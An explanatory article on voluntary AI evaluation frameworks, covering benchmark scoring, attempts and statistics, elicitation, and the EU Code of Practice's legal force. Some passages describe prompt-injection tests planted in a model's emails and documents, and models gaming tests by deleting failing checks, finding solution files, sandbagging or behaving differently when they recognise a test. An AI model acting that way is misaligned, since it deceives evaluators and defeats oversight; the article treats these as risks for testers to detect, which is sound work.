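# Voluntary AI evaluation frameworks: how industry comes to adopt them and why they can be highly specific

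## What an AI evaluation framework contains and who writes it

An AI evaluation is a planned test of an AI model. It measures what the model can do, what it tends to do, or what a determined user can make it do. An evaluation framework is a document about such tests: it sets out which ones to run, how, when or by whom, or what to do with the results. A framework is voluntary if no law requires a company to follow it, whatever other pressure the company may feel. (Programmers also use "evaluation framework" for software that runs tests, such as Inspect, which is a different thing.)

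Few frameworks cover all of that. Some help an organisation design its own tests. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes one such draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which offers a four-stage method instead of one-size-fits-all tests. Other frameworks explain how to run existing tests properly. For example, government bodies from ten members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed the network's *Best Practice* guide in July 2026. The guide does not cover how to interpret results. AI developers' own policies tend to concentrate on that missing part, specifically what the company will do if a model turns out to have a dangerous ability.

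### Kinds of test

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method for comparing models. Benchmarks cost less to repeat than any other kind of test, and most of the detailed guidance is about them.

In red-teaming, people or programs attack a system to find its weak points. In a simple example from *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), NIST's AI testing centre, tested a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. CAISI planted 31 publicly known attacks in the emails, calendar entries and documents the model was handling, to see whether they could divert it into a malicious task. None of the attacks succeeded.

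In human trials, or uplift studies, researchers give some participants the AI system and others the status quo, such as an internet search, and compare how well the two groups do a task. These studies are slower and harder to run than benchmarks. For *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners about the methodological problems that arise at each stage of these studies.

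An audit is a check of a company, a model or a set of tests against stated criteria, usually by an outsider. People use the word more loosely in AI than in accounting. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) treats auditing as one of several related activities in which outside parties assess, evaluate or verify a system. The accounting firm PwC complained to a US government inquiry that, without a generally accepted body of standards, readers can learn little from the word "audit" about how much work the auditor did.

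One project can combine several kinds of evaluation. Amironesei, Godil and colleagues describe a NIST pilot in which five organisations submitted seven AI applications for model testing, red-teaming and field testing. In the field tests, ordinary users used the applications in close to real conditions.

### From a question to a score

CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 also includes an ordinary automated test of the model's software engineering ability, which is a good example to follow from start to finish. The model scored 75.3%, plus or minus 2.0, on one benchmark. That figure depends on a number of decisions, most of which a different tester could reasonably have made differently.

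**Tasks.** CAISI used SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 489 real problems from 12 popular open-source code repositories. For each problem, the model gets the code and a written description of a requested change, and it has to edit the code to make that change. CAISI also ran PortBench, its own unpublished benchmark, in which models rewrite command-line tools in another programming language. Both benchmarks test software engineering, but they rank models in different orders. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on SWE-Bench Verified, 87.1% to 81.0%, but lost to it on PortBench, 60.7% to 78.0%.

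The choice of tasks can also change the overall verdict on a model. When CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese model, in April 2026, the model matched American models about two months old on the developer's own selection of benchmarks, but only one about eight months old on CAISI's. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't have chosen them to get this result, though that doesn't prove they were the right ones.

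**The model** being tested can run in several forms. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers. It used a compressed version because Z.ai seems to serve that version to its users. To check its setup, CAISI reproduced Z.ai's published results on two other benchmarks.

For its mathematics benchmarks, CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai that tells the model how to lay out its answer. Scores on the same problems were 5 to 10% lower without that prompt.

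**Tools and budget.** To repair software, a model needs a surrounding program, called a scaffold, that lets it run commands, read the results and try again. The tester also has to decide when to stop it, for example by limiting the number of tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. In the DeepSeek evaluation, CAISI used a standard scaffold from Inspect and set a budget of 500,000 weighted tokens for SWE-Bench Verified and a million for PortBench. CAISI says its SWE-Bench scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', and thinks the likely reasons are differences in prompts, scaffolding and token budgets. Two evaluators can therefore publish different scores for the same model on the same benchmark even if neither made a mistake.

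Testers use prompts, tools, computing time and tuning to bring out the ability a model has, which they call elicitation. With too little elicitation, the test underestimates the model. A tester who keeps adjusting the prompt on the same questions that produce the final score gets an inflated score, so the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science tells evaluators to keep a separate set of questions for the final run.

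An evaluation framework needs a way to grade answers. For SWE-Bench Verified, a computer can run test cases on the edited code. Essays and conversations can't be checked this way, and testers increasingly have another AI model grade them, which adds noise to the scores. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a paper on a Tamil-language model, reports that one AI judge marked the same replies to 100 test items four times, with the judge's deliberate randomness switched off, and found 57, 46, 49 and 52 of them usable. That 11-point spread from the marking alone is larger than many of the differences between models that companies advertise.

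**Statistics.** The "plus or minus 2.0" is about the standard error expected from 489 independent pass-or-fail problems with a success rate near 75%. A conventional 95% interval would then run from roughly 71% to 79%. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 73.6% on the same benchmark, so the test gives little reason to call either model better. The interval covers only chance variation, not the effect of a different prompt or a larger budget, which could easily be bigger.

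### The number of attempts

The score also changes with the number of attempts a tester allows and how many must succeed, even if the model's behavior doesn't. Suppose a model has a 0.2 probability of solving a task on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. A tester who allows one attempt will report 20% on average. A second tester allows five attempts and counts the task as solved if any of them succeeds. The model fails all five with probability 0.8⁵, or about 0.33, so this tester reports about 67%. Researchers call this measure pass@5. A third tester, who cares about reliability, might require all five attempts to succeed and would report 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%.

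All three testers are honest and have tested the same model on the same task. Their figures are comparable only if a framework fixes the number of attempts and how to count them, or at least gets every tester to state both.

A reader also cannot convert one figure into another afterwards. The 67% assumes that every task in the benchmark is equally hard for the model. If the model instead solves a fifth of the tasks every time and never solves the rest, extra attempts gain nothing and pass@5 stays at 20%. A one-attempt score of 20% is therefore compatible with any five-attempt score from 20% to 67%, depending on how the successes are spread across tasks. The spread matters in practice because a user can work around an agent that always fails on the same tasks. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by researchers at Princeton University, points out that ordinary accuracy figures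 cannot distinguish such an agent from one that fails unpredictably. The researchers want repeated runs to be a basic requirement (they use five per task), and they criticize the NIST draft for treating the number of trials mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty.

Effects of this size occur in real data. *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (2026) reports a small model's scores on 421 programming problems, with an AI judge deciding what counts as a success. The model scored 84.12% with one attempt, 96.10% with 32 and 97.15% with 128, all calculated from a single set of saved answers. As the number of attempts rose, its lead over a retrained version of itself shrank from 16 percentage points to less than one, so allowing many attempts can hide a large difference between two models.

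Two models can also change places in a ranking depending on how success is measured. *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking tasks for AI agents, gave a Gemini model and an Opus model eight attempts at each of 25 tasks. By its counts, Gemini ranks higher if one success is enough, having completed 76% of the tasks at least once to Opus's 68%. If all eight attempts must succeed, Opus ranks higher, with 24% of the tasks to Gemini's 0%. The right measure depends on the purpose. The first suits someone worried about a criminal who can keep retrying, and the second suits a bank that wants to automate its back office.

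A protocol that specifies these details can be short. The benchmark for coding agents in *sudo L7* (2026) gives each model three attempts at each of 60 tasks, with up to five hours per attempt. An attempt passes only if it meets every criterion in the top two grades of importance. The score is the average share of attempts that pass, so extra attempts make it steadier without raising it.

### Who writes frameworks, and what they can compel

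**Government institutes** write much of the general guidance. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft for technical staff at AI developers, companies that deploy AI and outside evaluators, with the stated aim of "voluntary adoption". On November 24, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) introduced a draft on human trials, open for comment until February 22, 2027. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the US government's current term for AI, and CAISI has become CAISSI to match.) Both drafts are voluntary. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House's framework for testing models' hacking abilities is voluntary too.

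An institute can test any model on its own if the developer has released the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and it can publish the results, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2. For closed models, it depends much more on the developer's cooperation.

**International networks** have even less power. The network behind the *Best Practice* guide has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, Kenya and the European Union. It cannot make law, though some of its members can at home, and its guide consists of things that evaluators "should" do. The network can offer agreement, so that tests in Seoul and London mean roughly the same thing.

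**Standards bodies** such as ISO and IEC, the international organisations for technical standards, publish both requirements and guidelines. NTIA's *Role of Standards* (2024), from the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications, explains that requirements contain "shall" and guidelines contain "should" or "may". A company has to meet the requirements only if it wants to claim that it meets the standard, or if a law or a contract makes the standard compulsory. NTIA also observes that standards often give ways to measure a risk without fixing the level at which it becomes unacceptable, so a customer cannot infer from compliance that the product is safe enough. An ISO/IEC standard takes about three years from proposal to publication. NIST's *Outline* for a standard on AI testing is a current attempt to give this process a head start, and in it NIST asks reviewers how the proposal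 would fit with existing ISO/IEC guidance.

Industry consortia bring competitors together on a common test. MLCommons, whose members include technology companies and universities, publishes AILuminate, a benchmark that measures how chatbots respond to hazardous requests. A consortium can set conditions for its members and for anyone who wants to quote an official score, but a company that dislikes the conditions can choose not to take part.

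**Nonprofits** cannot compel anyone, and they usually need a developer's permission to test an unreleased model. Their influence comes from having done the work first. The evaluation group METR published an example protocol for testing AI agents in 2024, and two years later the international network was referring evaluators to that protocol for matters the network's own guide doesn't cover.

**Developers** are the exception, since a company can order its staff to follow its own framework. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safeguards to what the company's models can do, is the best-known example. But Anthropic can also change the policy. Firms that sell data and testing services write tests too, sometimes together with government. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) covers DualChem, a benchmark meant to help government agencies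 judge the risks of AI models in chemistry.

Except for a developer directing its own staff, none of these authors can force a company to run a particular test in a particular way just by writing it down. Yet companies run the tests, and the documents specify details as fine as how many questions to set aside for the final score. Why do companies follow documents they are free to ignore, and why would anyone write them in so much detail?

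## What makes an evaluation regime binding or voluntary

A company's freedom to ignore a document is usually a matter of degree. Political scientists who study international agreements met this problem long before it arose in AI policy, because governments sign many texts that look like law but commit them to very little. In *The Concept of Legalization*, Abbott, Keohane, Moravcsik and colleagues (2000) proposed measuring three features of such texts separately.

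### Obligation, specificity and delegation

Obligation is the degree to which a rule legally binds those it addresses. Precision, or specificity, is how clearly the rule defines the conduct it requires, allows or forbids. Delegation is the authority that third parties have to apply and interpret the rule, settle disputes about it, and sometimes make further rules. Abbott and colleagues were writing about states, but the distinctions apply fairly easily to companies.

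They call the three dimensions "conceptually independent", so a high value on one does not imply a high value on another. AI policy has examples of every combination of obligation and specificity:

- **Binding and exact.** The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer then has two weeks to notify the European Commission, the EU's executive.
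- **Binding and vague.** Article 55 of the same law requires developers of these models to evaluate them "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". It doesn't list the protocols or the tools.
- **Non-binding and exact.** The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is optional, but some of its deadlines are only days long. As Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains, a company that signs has five business days to give regulators an unredacted copy of its safety framework once it has confirmed it. If a serious incident affects critical infrastructure, the company has two days to report it.
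- **Non-binding and vague.** Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia are among the companies that agreed to the ten Dumfries House Principles, which LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, reported on in December 2026. The companies promise "a human-centred approach" to AI.

Delegation can also vary separately. A company can hire an auditor to check it against a standard it was free to ignore, which is delegation without obligation. Conversely, developers of general-purpose models had duties under the AI Act from August 2025, but the Commission had no power to enforce them for the first year.

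In practice the dimensions tend to go together. Abbott and colleagues cite a US State Department manual according to which very general undertakings, with no criteria for performance, often reflect an intent not to be legally bound. But they also mention agreements in which states used precise language to avoid a legal obligation. So a reader can't tell from an agreement's level of detail whether it is legally binding.

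An exact rule does not always constrain people more than a vague one, either. Abbott and colleagues borrow an example from the legal scholar Fred Schauer. Drivers on a road normally go 50 miles per hour and take "slowly" to mean ten below normal. A sign reading "drive slowly" brings them down to 40, whereas a speed limit of 55 changes nothing. Similarly, a duty to test to the state of the art could demand more of a careful AI developer than a detailed checklist that the developer already exceeds. But Abbott and colleagues add that a vague rule usually lets people interpret it in their own favor, unless someone else has the authority to decide what it means. How much a vague duty constrains people therefore depends heavily on delegation.

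### From advice to legal duty

The consequences for a company of declining a framework, or of accepting it and then falling short, help to place the framework between guidance and law. They give roughly six degrees of bindingness.

| Degree | A company that declines | A company that accepts and falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Faces no direct consequence | Faces no direct consequence |
| Public pledge | May face criticism | Loses some credibility |
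| Contract | Loses the deal | Can face a claim for breach |
| Condition of a benefit | Goes without the benefit | Can lose the benefit |
| Accepted route to showing compliance | Has to show compliance another way | Has to show compliance another way, or is in breach of the underlying duty |
| Legal duty | Cannot decline, short of leaving the market | Faces fines or other penalties |

NIST's draft guidance on benchmarks is almost purely advisory. The European Commission's guidelines on the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models are less so. The Commission states that they are not legally binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but also that it will base its enforcement on the guidelines. A company can disregard them, but it then risks a court rejecting its own reading of the Act.

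Public pledges include the Dumfries House Principles and the September 2026 agreement between the White House and six AI companies, which Duball describes as self-regulation in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. A contract is legally binding even though no law required anyone to sign it. For example, a hospital could refuse to buy a diagnostic model unless the seller agrees to report results on a named benchmark. The seller can decline, but if it signs and never runs the test, the hospital can sue.

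The AI Act also contains a clear example of a condition of a benefit. Each EU country must set up a "regulatory sandbox", a scheme in which companies develop and test AI systems under official supervision. A company that stays out loses nothing it already had. In the marked-up text of the Act in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Article 57 protects participants from administrative fines under the Act if they keep to the agreed plan and follow the authority's guidance in good faith, though they remain liable for damage to third parties.

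The fifth degree is the hardest to classify because it attaches an optional document to a compulsory duty. The EU's Code of Practice is the main example in AI evaluation.

### The EU Code of Practice

Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models (mostly the companies that develop them) to keep technical documentation, including the results of their evaluations, and give it to regulators on request. Open-source models are exempt from this unless they pose "systemic risk", the Act's term for the large-scale risks of the most capable models. Article 55 also requires providers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them (including by adversarial testing), assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models from theft and attack.

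These articles leave out much of the detail, so Article 56 requires the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, to encourage codes of practice that supply it. Independent experts wrote the current Code, and the Commission published it on July 10, 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter covers model testing and is relevant only to the Article 55 duties. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have since confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance.

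Signing the Code is optional. In September 2026 the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies that had signed all of it. The best known are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The others are AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow and WRITER. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets its transparency and copyright duties. Meta, which announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, was not on the list. Neither were Z.ai and DeepSeek, the Chinese developers whose models CAISI tested.

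A company that declines to sign the Code keeps all its duties under the Act. According to the European Commission's (2025) Q&A on signing, it must demonstrate compliance by other adequate means and report its measures to the AI Office. The Commission also expects it to explain why those measures are enough, for instance through a "gap analysis" comparing them with those in the Code. The company may also receive more requests for information and for access to its models, because the AI Office knows less about what it is doing.

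A company that refuses the Code may still end up going through it measure by measure, explaining where it differs and why. The Commission suggests this gap analysis only as one way to show compliance, but a company looking for a safe way to satisfy the regulator will probably do it.

A company that signs and falls short is treated fairly leniently. The Commission promised to help signatories that had not put every measure in place immediately after signing, and to assume they were acting in good faith. A signatory can also withdraw at any time.

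Breaking a commitment in the Code is not in itself a ground for a fine. The European Commission's *Article 101* (2026), the provision on fines, lists four grounds: infringing the Act, failing to answer a request for information properly, failing to carry out a measure the Commission has requested, and refusing access to a model for evaluation. If a signatory sends its safety framework to the AI Office three weeks late, the delay alone breaks a commitment but probably not the law, because Articles 53 and 55 set no deadline for this. If the company never evaluated the model at all, it has breached Article 55, whether or not it signed the Code.

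Signing a code of practice can still affect the size of a fine. When the Commission sets the amount, Article 101 requires it to take into account the commitments the company made in the code, but does not specify whether they should raise or lower the fine. Presumably a company that kept its commitments would argue for a smaller fine, and one that ignored them would find it harder to claim that it had done its best.

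The duty to evaluate is binding, but companies can choose whether to use the Code to show that they have met it.

### Whether the Code gives a presumption of conformity

Some commentators credit the Code with more legal force than this. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, wrote that the Code offers a "presumption of conformity" and called this a strong incentive to sign. In EU product law, a presumption of conformity means that if a company meets the relevant standard, regulators must assume it complies with the law unless they can show otherwise.

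The Act reserves this advantage for harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Under Articles 53(4) and 55(2), providers "may rely on codes of practice" to demonstrate compliance "until a harmonised standard is published". Both articles give a "presumption of conformity" to providers that comply with harmonised standards, as far as the standards cover the duties in question, but neither gives one to providers that follow a code.

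The EU's legislators have since clarified the status of codes of practice in the Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 law amending the Act. It entered into force on July 27, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). According to recital 41 in the text from the Council of the EU (2026), codes of practice have limited legal effect and "do not grant a presumption of conformity". Recitals explain a law and don't create rules of their own, but this one agrees with the wording of the articles, which the Omnibus left unchanged in this respect.

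The same amendment removed a power that could have made the Code more like law. The original Article 56(6) allowed the Commission to approve a code by an implementing act and give it "general validity" within the EU. CSET's article anticipated such an act. A code with general validity might have had some effect on companies that never signed it. The Commission now only assesses whether a code is adequate and publishes the assessment.

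The distinction may not matter much to a company in an ordinary year, since the Commission has said that for signatories it will focus on checking that they follow the Code. It could matter a great deal in a dispute. A company with a presumption of conformity can wait for the regulator to prove a failure. A signatory of the Code has a recognised way of making its case, but the Commission can still find that case inadequate. This might happen if testing methods advance and the Code isn't updated, because Article 55 requires companies to follow the state of the art. The AI Office plans to review the Code at least every two years, which is a long time in this field.

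### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models only since August 2, 2026. It can now request information, demand access to a model in order to evaluate it, require a company to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall a model. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the limit for companies with a turnover above €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. Models that were already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

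In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission (2026) describes technical "compliance dialogues" with companies as its first tool of choice and says it will use its formal powers where dialogue isn't sufficient. It also reports that most of the relevant providers have signed the Code and are implementing it.

The AI Office took its first formal step three weeks later, on August 24, when it sent requests for information to providers of general-purpose models, with additional questions on Article 55 for those whose models pose systemic risk. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler concludes from these requests that the office expects companies to have signed the Code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents such providers in the EU,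 so this reading is informed, but it also comes from someone who sells compliance services.

If that reading is right, the AI Office is going slightly further than the Act does. The Act requires companies that don't sign the Code to comply with Articles 53 and 55 by other adequate means, but it doesn't require them to comply with the Code's chapters. A company could in principle meet Article 55 with a quite different approach to testing, but that approach will be harder to defend to a regulator that asks about each chapter in turn.

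However, the AI Office has limited capacity to enforce this. Its evaluation unit has 36 staff, according to Stan (2026), *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. A unit of that size can't examine every model closely, so the Commission has its own reason to want companies to sign. Checking 21 companies against one text is much less work than assessing 21 different arguments that some other method is adequate.

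### Choice under threat of regulation

One could object that the Code is effectively regulation and not voluntary at all. The companies signed a document that the regulator favors, knowing that it would soon be able to fine them hundreds of millions of euros.

The objection is right about the threat, which is probably a large part of why so many companies signed. But a framework is voluntary, as defined here, if no law requires the company to follow it, whatever other pressure the company faces. If the word applied only to choices made without pressure, hardly any framework would qualify, since customers, insurers, competitors and governments all push companies towards particular tests. It would also be impossible to ask which of these pressures leads companies to adopt voluntary frameworks, because any framework adopted under pressure would no longer count as voluntary.

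Looking at what a company can be fined for gives a better answer than pointing to a definition. A robber who demands your money or your life takes away the option of keeping both, but the Code didn't take away an option in this sense. Without it, Meta would still have to comply with Article 55 and convince the Commission that it had. The Commission can fine Meta for failing to do that, but not for declining to sign. Firms under the same law also made different choices, which fits this account. Most of the large developers signed the whole Code, xAI signed one of its three chapters, and Meta signed none.

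The gap analysis and the extra requests for information suggest that refusing the Code leaves a company somewhat worse off than if nobody had written it, which this answer overlooks. Once a regulator has an approved text, any other approach looks like a deviation that needs explaining. Large companies can afford lawyers for this, but the cost might be enough to make a small developer sign.

The objection would succeed if the Commission rejected every method of compliance that departed from the Code, because following the Code would then be compulsory in practice, even though Articles 53 and 55 allow other methods. The cases to watch are therefore Meta's compliance with all of its duties and xAI's compliance on transparency and copyright, where the Commission has to judge companies that chose not to rely on the Code.

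## What it means for a framework to be specific

Abbott and colleagues treat precision as a single scale. That is too coarse for evaluation frameworks, because a text can fix exactly how to run a test and still leave open what score is good enough. Take the hospital that will buy a diagnostic model only if the seller reports its results on a named benchmark. If the contract stops there, the two sides can still disagree about almost everything that matters. A full clause would settle six questions:

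1. **Subject.** What does the test measure? It could be overall accuracy on chest X-rays, or only how often the model misses a tumour.
2. **Procedure.** Which images and prompts does the tester use, how many attempts does the model get, and how does the tester grade the answers?
3. **Tester.** Does the seller run the test, or the hospital, or a laboratory that neither of them controls?
4. **Timing.** Does the test happen once before the sale, or again after every update?
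5. **Pass mark.** What result is acceptable? The clause might allow the model to miss at most 2% of tumours.
6. **Consequence.** If the model falls short, does the hospital cancel the purchase, pay less, or just file the report?

A text is specific on one of these questions if it settles the answer without relying on the reader's judgement. A phrase like "before the sale" can do this without a number. Even a text that gives numbers may leave the answer to judgement, since such texts often offer them only as a starting point.

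### Length, strictness and validity

A long framework isn't always specific. The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) is 40 pages long, but much of it depends on the word "appropriate". For example, companies that sign must develop "appropriate systemic risk scenarios, including regarding the number and level of detail", so each company decides how many scenarios to write and how detailed to make them. The glossary defines "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose", which barely narrows the requirement. The *sudo L7* protocol for coding agents is only a few sentences long and leaves much less open to interpretation.

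A specific framework isn't necessarily strict. Suppose a framework passes any model that correctly answers at least 100 of 1,000 multiple-choice questions with four options each. The rule is unambiguous, but a model that guesses at random would pass with about 250 correct answers.

A test can be precise without being valid, that is, without measuring what its users take it to measure. GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, is a precise test, but Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* describes how people often use it to support inflated claims about AI reasoning. A reader who sees a GPQA score learns quite precisely how the model did on those questions, but much less about whether it could do a scientist's job.

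Making a test more exact can make it less valid. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a best-practice guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, warns that automatic grading pushes evaluators towards whatever a machine can easily score. Someone writing a test who wants to remove all ambiguity will prefer multiple-choice questions to essays, even if the test is meant to measure how well a model explains something.

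### Five texts compared

The table applies the six questions to four voluntary texts and, for contrast, to one legal duty, Article 55 of the EU AI Act. NIST AI 800-2, the January 2026 draft on benchmarks, was still an initial public draft when the network cited it in July. NIST's November draft on human trials is a separate document. The table takes the wording of NIST AI 800-2 from the Princeton researchers' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft*, which goes through the draft practice by practice.

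The EU Code row covers the technical requirements in Appendix 3 and the rules on acceptable risk in the main text of the chapter. The AILuminate row describes version 1.0, which MLCommons released in December 2024.

| Text | Subject | Procedure | Tester | Timing | Pass mark | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-2 (draft) | Evaluator chooses | Detailed but flexible: "consider reporting both aggregate statistics and item-level results" | Any developer, deployer or outside evaluator | Open | Open | Open |
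| International network's guide | Evaluator chooses, but needs "a precise and operational definition" | Very detailed: a tuning set should "typically be 70-80% of the items" | Written for third-party evaluators; no required qualifications | Order of steps only | Open: "interpretation of results is also not in scope" | Open |
| EU Code, Appendix 3 and related measures | Four named risks, plus others the company identifies | "At least state-of-the-art" methods, with some minimum conditions | Qualified staff and usually "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" | Before release; reports updated "at least every six months" for the most capable models | Company sets its own "measurable" tiers | Detailed: restrict, "withdraw, or recall the model, as necessary" |
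| AILuminate 1.0 | Responses to 12 categories of hazardous request | Fixed prompts and grading system | MLCommons, for official results | Open | Five grades with numerical limits | Open |
| Article 55, AI Act | Systemic risks | "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art" | The provider | Open | Open | Provider must mitigate the risks |

All four voluntary texts are more specific about procedure than the binding one. The two guides give instructions for running a test, while the Code mostly describes the standard a test has to meet.

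### Deciding what to measure

The network wants evaluators to begin by writing down why they are testing. They should then define the ability they want to measure, list what the definition excludes, and measure the ability's components separately. For example, "good at science" might become "able to answer graduate-level science questions", which is narrower but testable.

Next, evaluators survey existing benchmarks and check each against that definition. The network tells them to read test items by hand where possible, and to avoid benchmarks so easy that all the leading models score about the same. They should also consider contamination, which happens when a model has seen the questions or the format in training and scores higher than it would on new material.

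The network recommends deciding how many questions a benchmark needs with a power analysis, which calculates how large a test must be to detect a difference of a given size. For instance, suppose an evaluator wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a model with a true success rate of 80% and one with a rate of 75%, using the usual 5% significance level. If the two sets of results are independent, each model has to attempt about 1,090 problems. The full SWE-Bench Verified has 500, of which CAISI ran 489. Fewer problems are enough if both models attempt the same ones and tend to fail on the same ones, but following the network's advice would still rule out many confident rankings.

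NIST's draft also has evaluators define an objective and then select benchmarks to match. It mentions worst-case behavior as a possible objective for high-stakes risk assessments, but it mainly covers what models can do. The Princeton researchers think this is too narrow. They ran 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic through more than 500 benchmark runs and measured four kinds of reliability: whether an agent behaves the same way each time, copes with small changes, can tell when it is likely to fail, and avoids severe harm when it does fail. Accuracy rose steadily among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, but overall reliability barely improved. The researchers call these findings preliminary and based on a limited set of benchmarks. Still, an evaluator could follow the draft and measure accuracy carefully, yet miss the reliability information a customer most needs.

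The Code is the only one of the three to name dangers that every company must examine:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or accidents
- loss of human control over a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers

Samwald and colleagues don't name a benchmark for any of these. Instead, Appendix 3 requires "internal validity", "external validity" and "reproducibility". Roughly, the result should reflect the model and not a flaw in the test, it should hold outside the test, and someone else should be able to get it again. The Code also requires some open-ended testing to look for behavior nobody thought to list.

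The network's guide has much more on how a test can fail these conditions. A model might search for the answers online, delete the checks it is failing, or find a solution file that the tester left behind. It might also behave differently when something in the prompt suggests that it is being tested. The network tells evaluators to cut off internet access unless the task needs it, read transcripts, and report any sign that the model recognised the test. The network admits that a model might recognise a test without mentioning it, and that nobody yet has a good way to measure this.

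### Elicitation

The network's most exact instructions concern elicitation. It suggests dividing the questions into three separate sets:

- An exploratory set of perhaps 2 to 5 questions, which the evaluator uses to see how the model behaves.
- A tuning set, typically 70 to 80% of the questions, for trying out prompts and settings.
- An evaluation set, typically the other 20 to 30%, which the evaluator doesn't look at until the final run.

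Keeping the sets apart prevents inflated scores but makes the final score less precise, because only 100 to 150 of the 500 problems in SWE-Bench Verified would be left to calculate it. For a model that solves 75% of the problems, the standard error would rise from about 2 percentage points to between 3.5 and 4.3. With 100 problems, a 95% interval would run from roughly 66.5% to 83.5%.

The percentages are very specific, but the network calls them a rule of thumb and notes in a footnote that the absolute size of the exploratory or tuning set usually matters more than its share. An evaluator who tunes on 100 problems and keeps 400 for the final score might therefore be following the advice sensibly without matching any of its percentages.

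Evaluators should also record every setting they tried, including the ones they abandoned. Settings include how random the model's answers are, how much it reasons before answering, which company's servers it runs on, and whether its safeguards are on. If the scores differ substantially from the developer's published ones, evaluators should investigate, because a faulty installation can make a model perform worse without anyone noticing.

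The network wants the same grading for all models but allows different prompts if the aim is to find out what each model can do at its best. Using one prompt for all models might help comparability, but a prompt that suits one model and confuses another wouldn't measure both at their best. NIST's draft has the same tension, since its principles for designing a test include both comparability and "performance optimization", its term for elicitation.

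Appendix 3 of the Code instead requires elicitation that is at least state of the art and that minimises the risks of testing the model with too little effort and of the model deceiving its testers, for example by deliberately performing badly (sandbagging). At a minimum, the testers must match the elicitation abilities of the people who might misuse the model in the scenario under study, and must use the model the way the company expects customers to, including with similar tools.

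If the scenario is a well-funded criminal group using the model to break into a power company, a tester who only types questions into an ordinary chat window hasn't met the condition, because such a group would build software around the model and might retrain it to stop refusing. The tester has to do something comparable, but the condition doesn't specify how good the group's software is or how much it would spend. Two honest companies could make different assumptions about these and so test with very different amounts of effort.

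An outsider with access to the records can quickly check whether an evaluator kept the three sets of questions apart. Checking the Code's condition, that the evaluator matched a capable criminal, takes expertise, and people will probably disagree about the answer. But an evaluator can keep the sets separate and still try only three bad prompts. The Code's condition is closer to what a regulator wants to know, and it doesn't go out of date when someone invents a better technique.

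### Grading and reporting

The network allows AI models to grade answers that no program can check, provided evaluators compare the AI judge's marks with human marks on a representative sample. Evaluators may also use several AI judges and measure how often the judges agree. They should keep complete logs of the model's answers and the judge's decisions, along with the model version and the exact code, so that someone else can look for mistakes. Appendix 3 of the Code has no comparable instructions on AI judges, although companies have to describe their scoring to the AI Office.

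NIST's draft covers the statistics. It distinguishes two sources of chance variation in a score. A model may answer the same question differently on another attempt, and the benchmark's questions are only a sample of those that somebody could have written. With *n* questions and *k* attempts at each, the variance of the average score is approximately

B/n + W/(nk)

where B is the variance in difficulty between questions and W is the average variance between attempts at the same question. Extra attempts shrink only the second term. Suppose that on 500 problems B is 0.12 and W is 0.0675, which fits a model that solves 75% of them overall. One attempt per problem gives a standard error of 1.94 percentage points, and five attempts give 1.63. Even unlimited attempts would only bring it down to 1.55.

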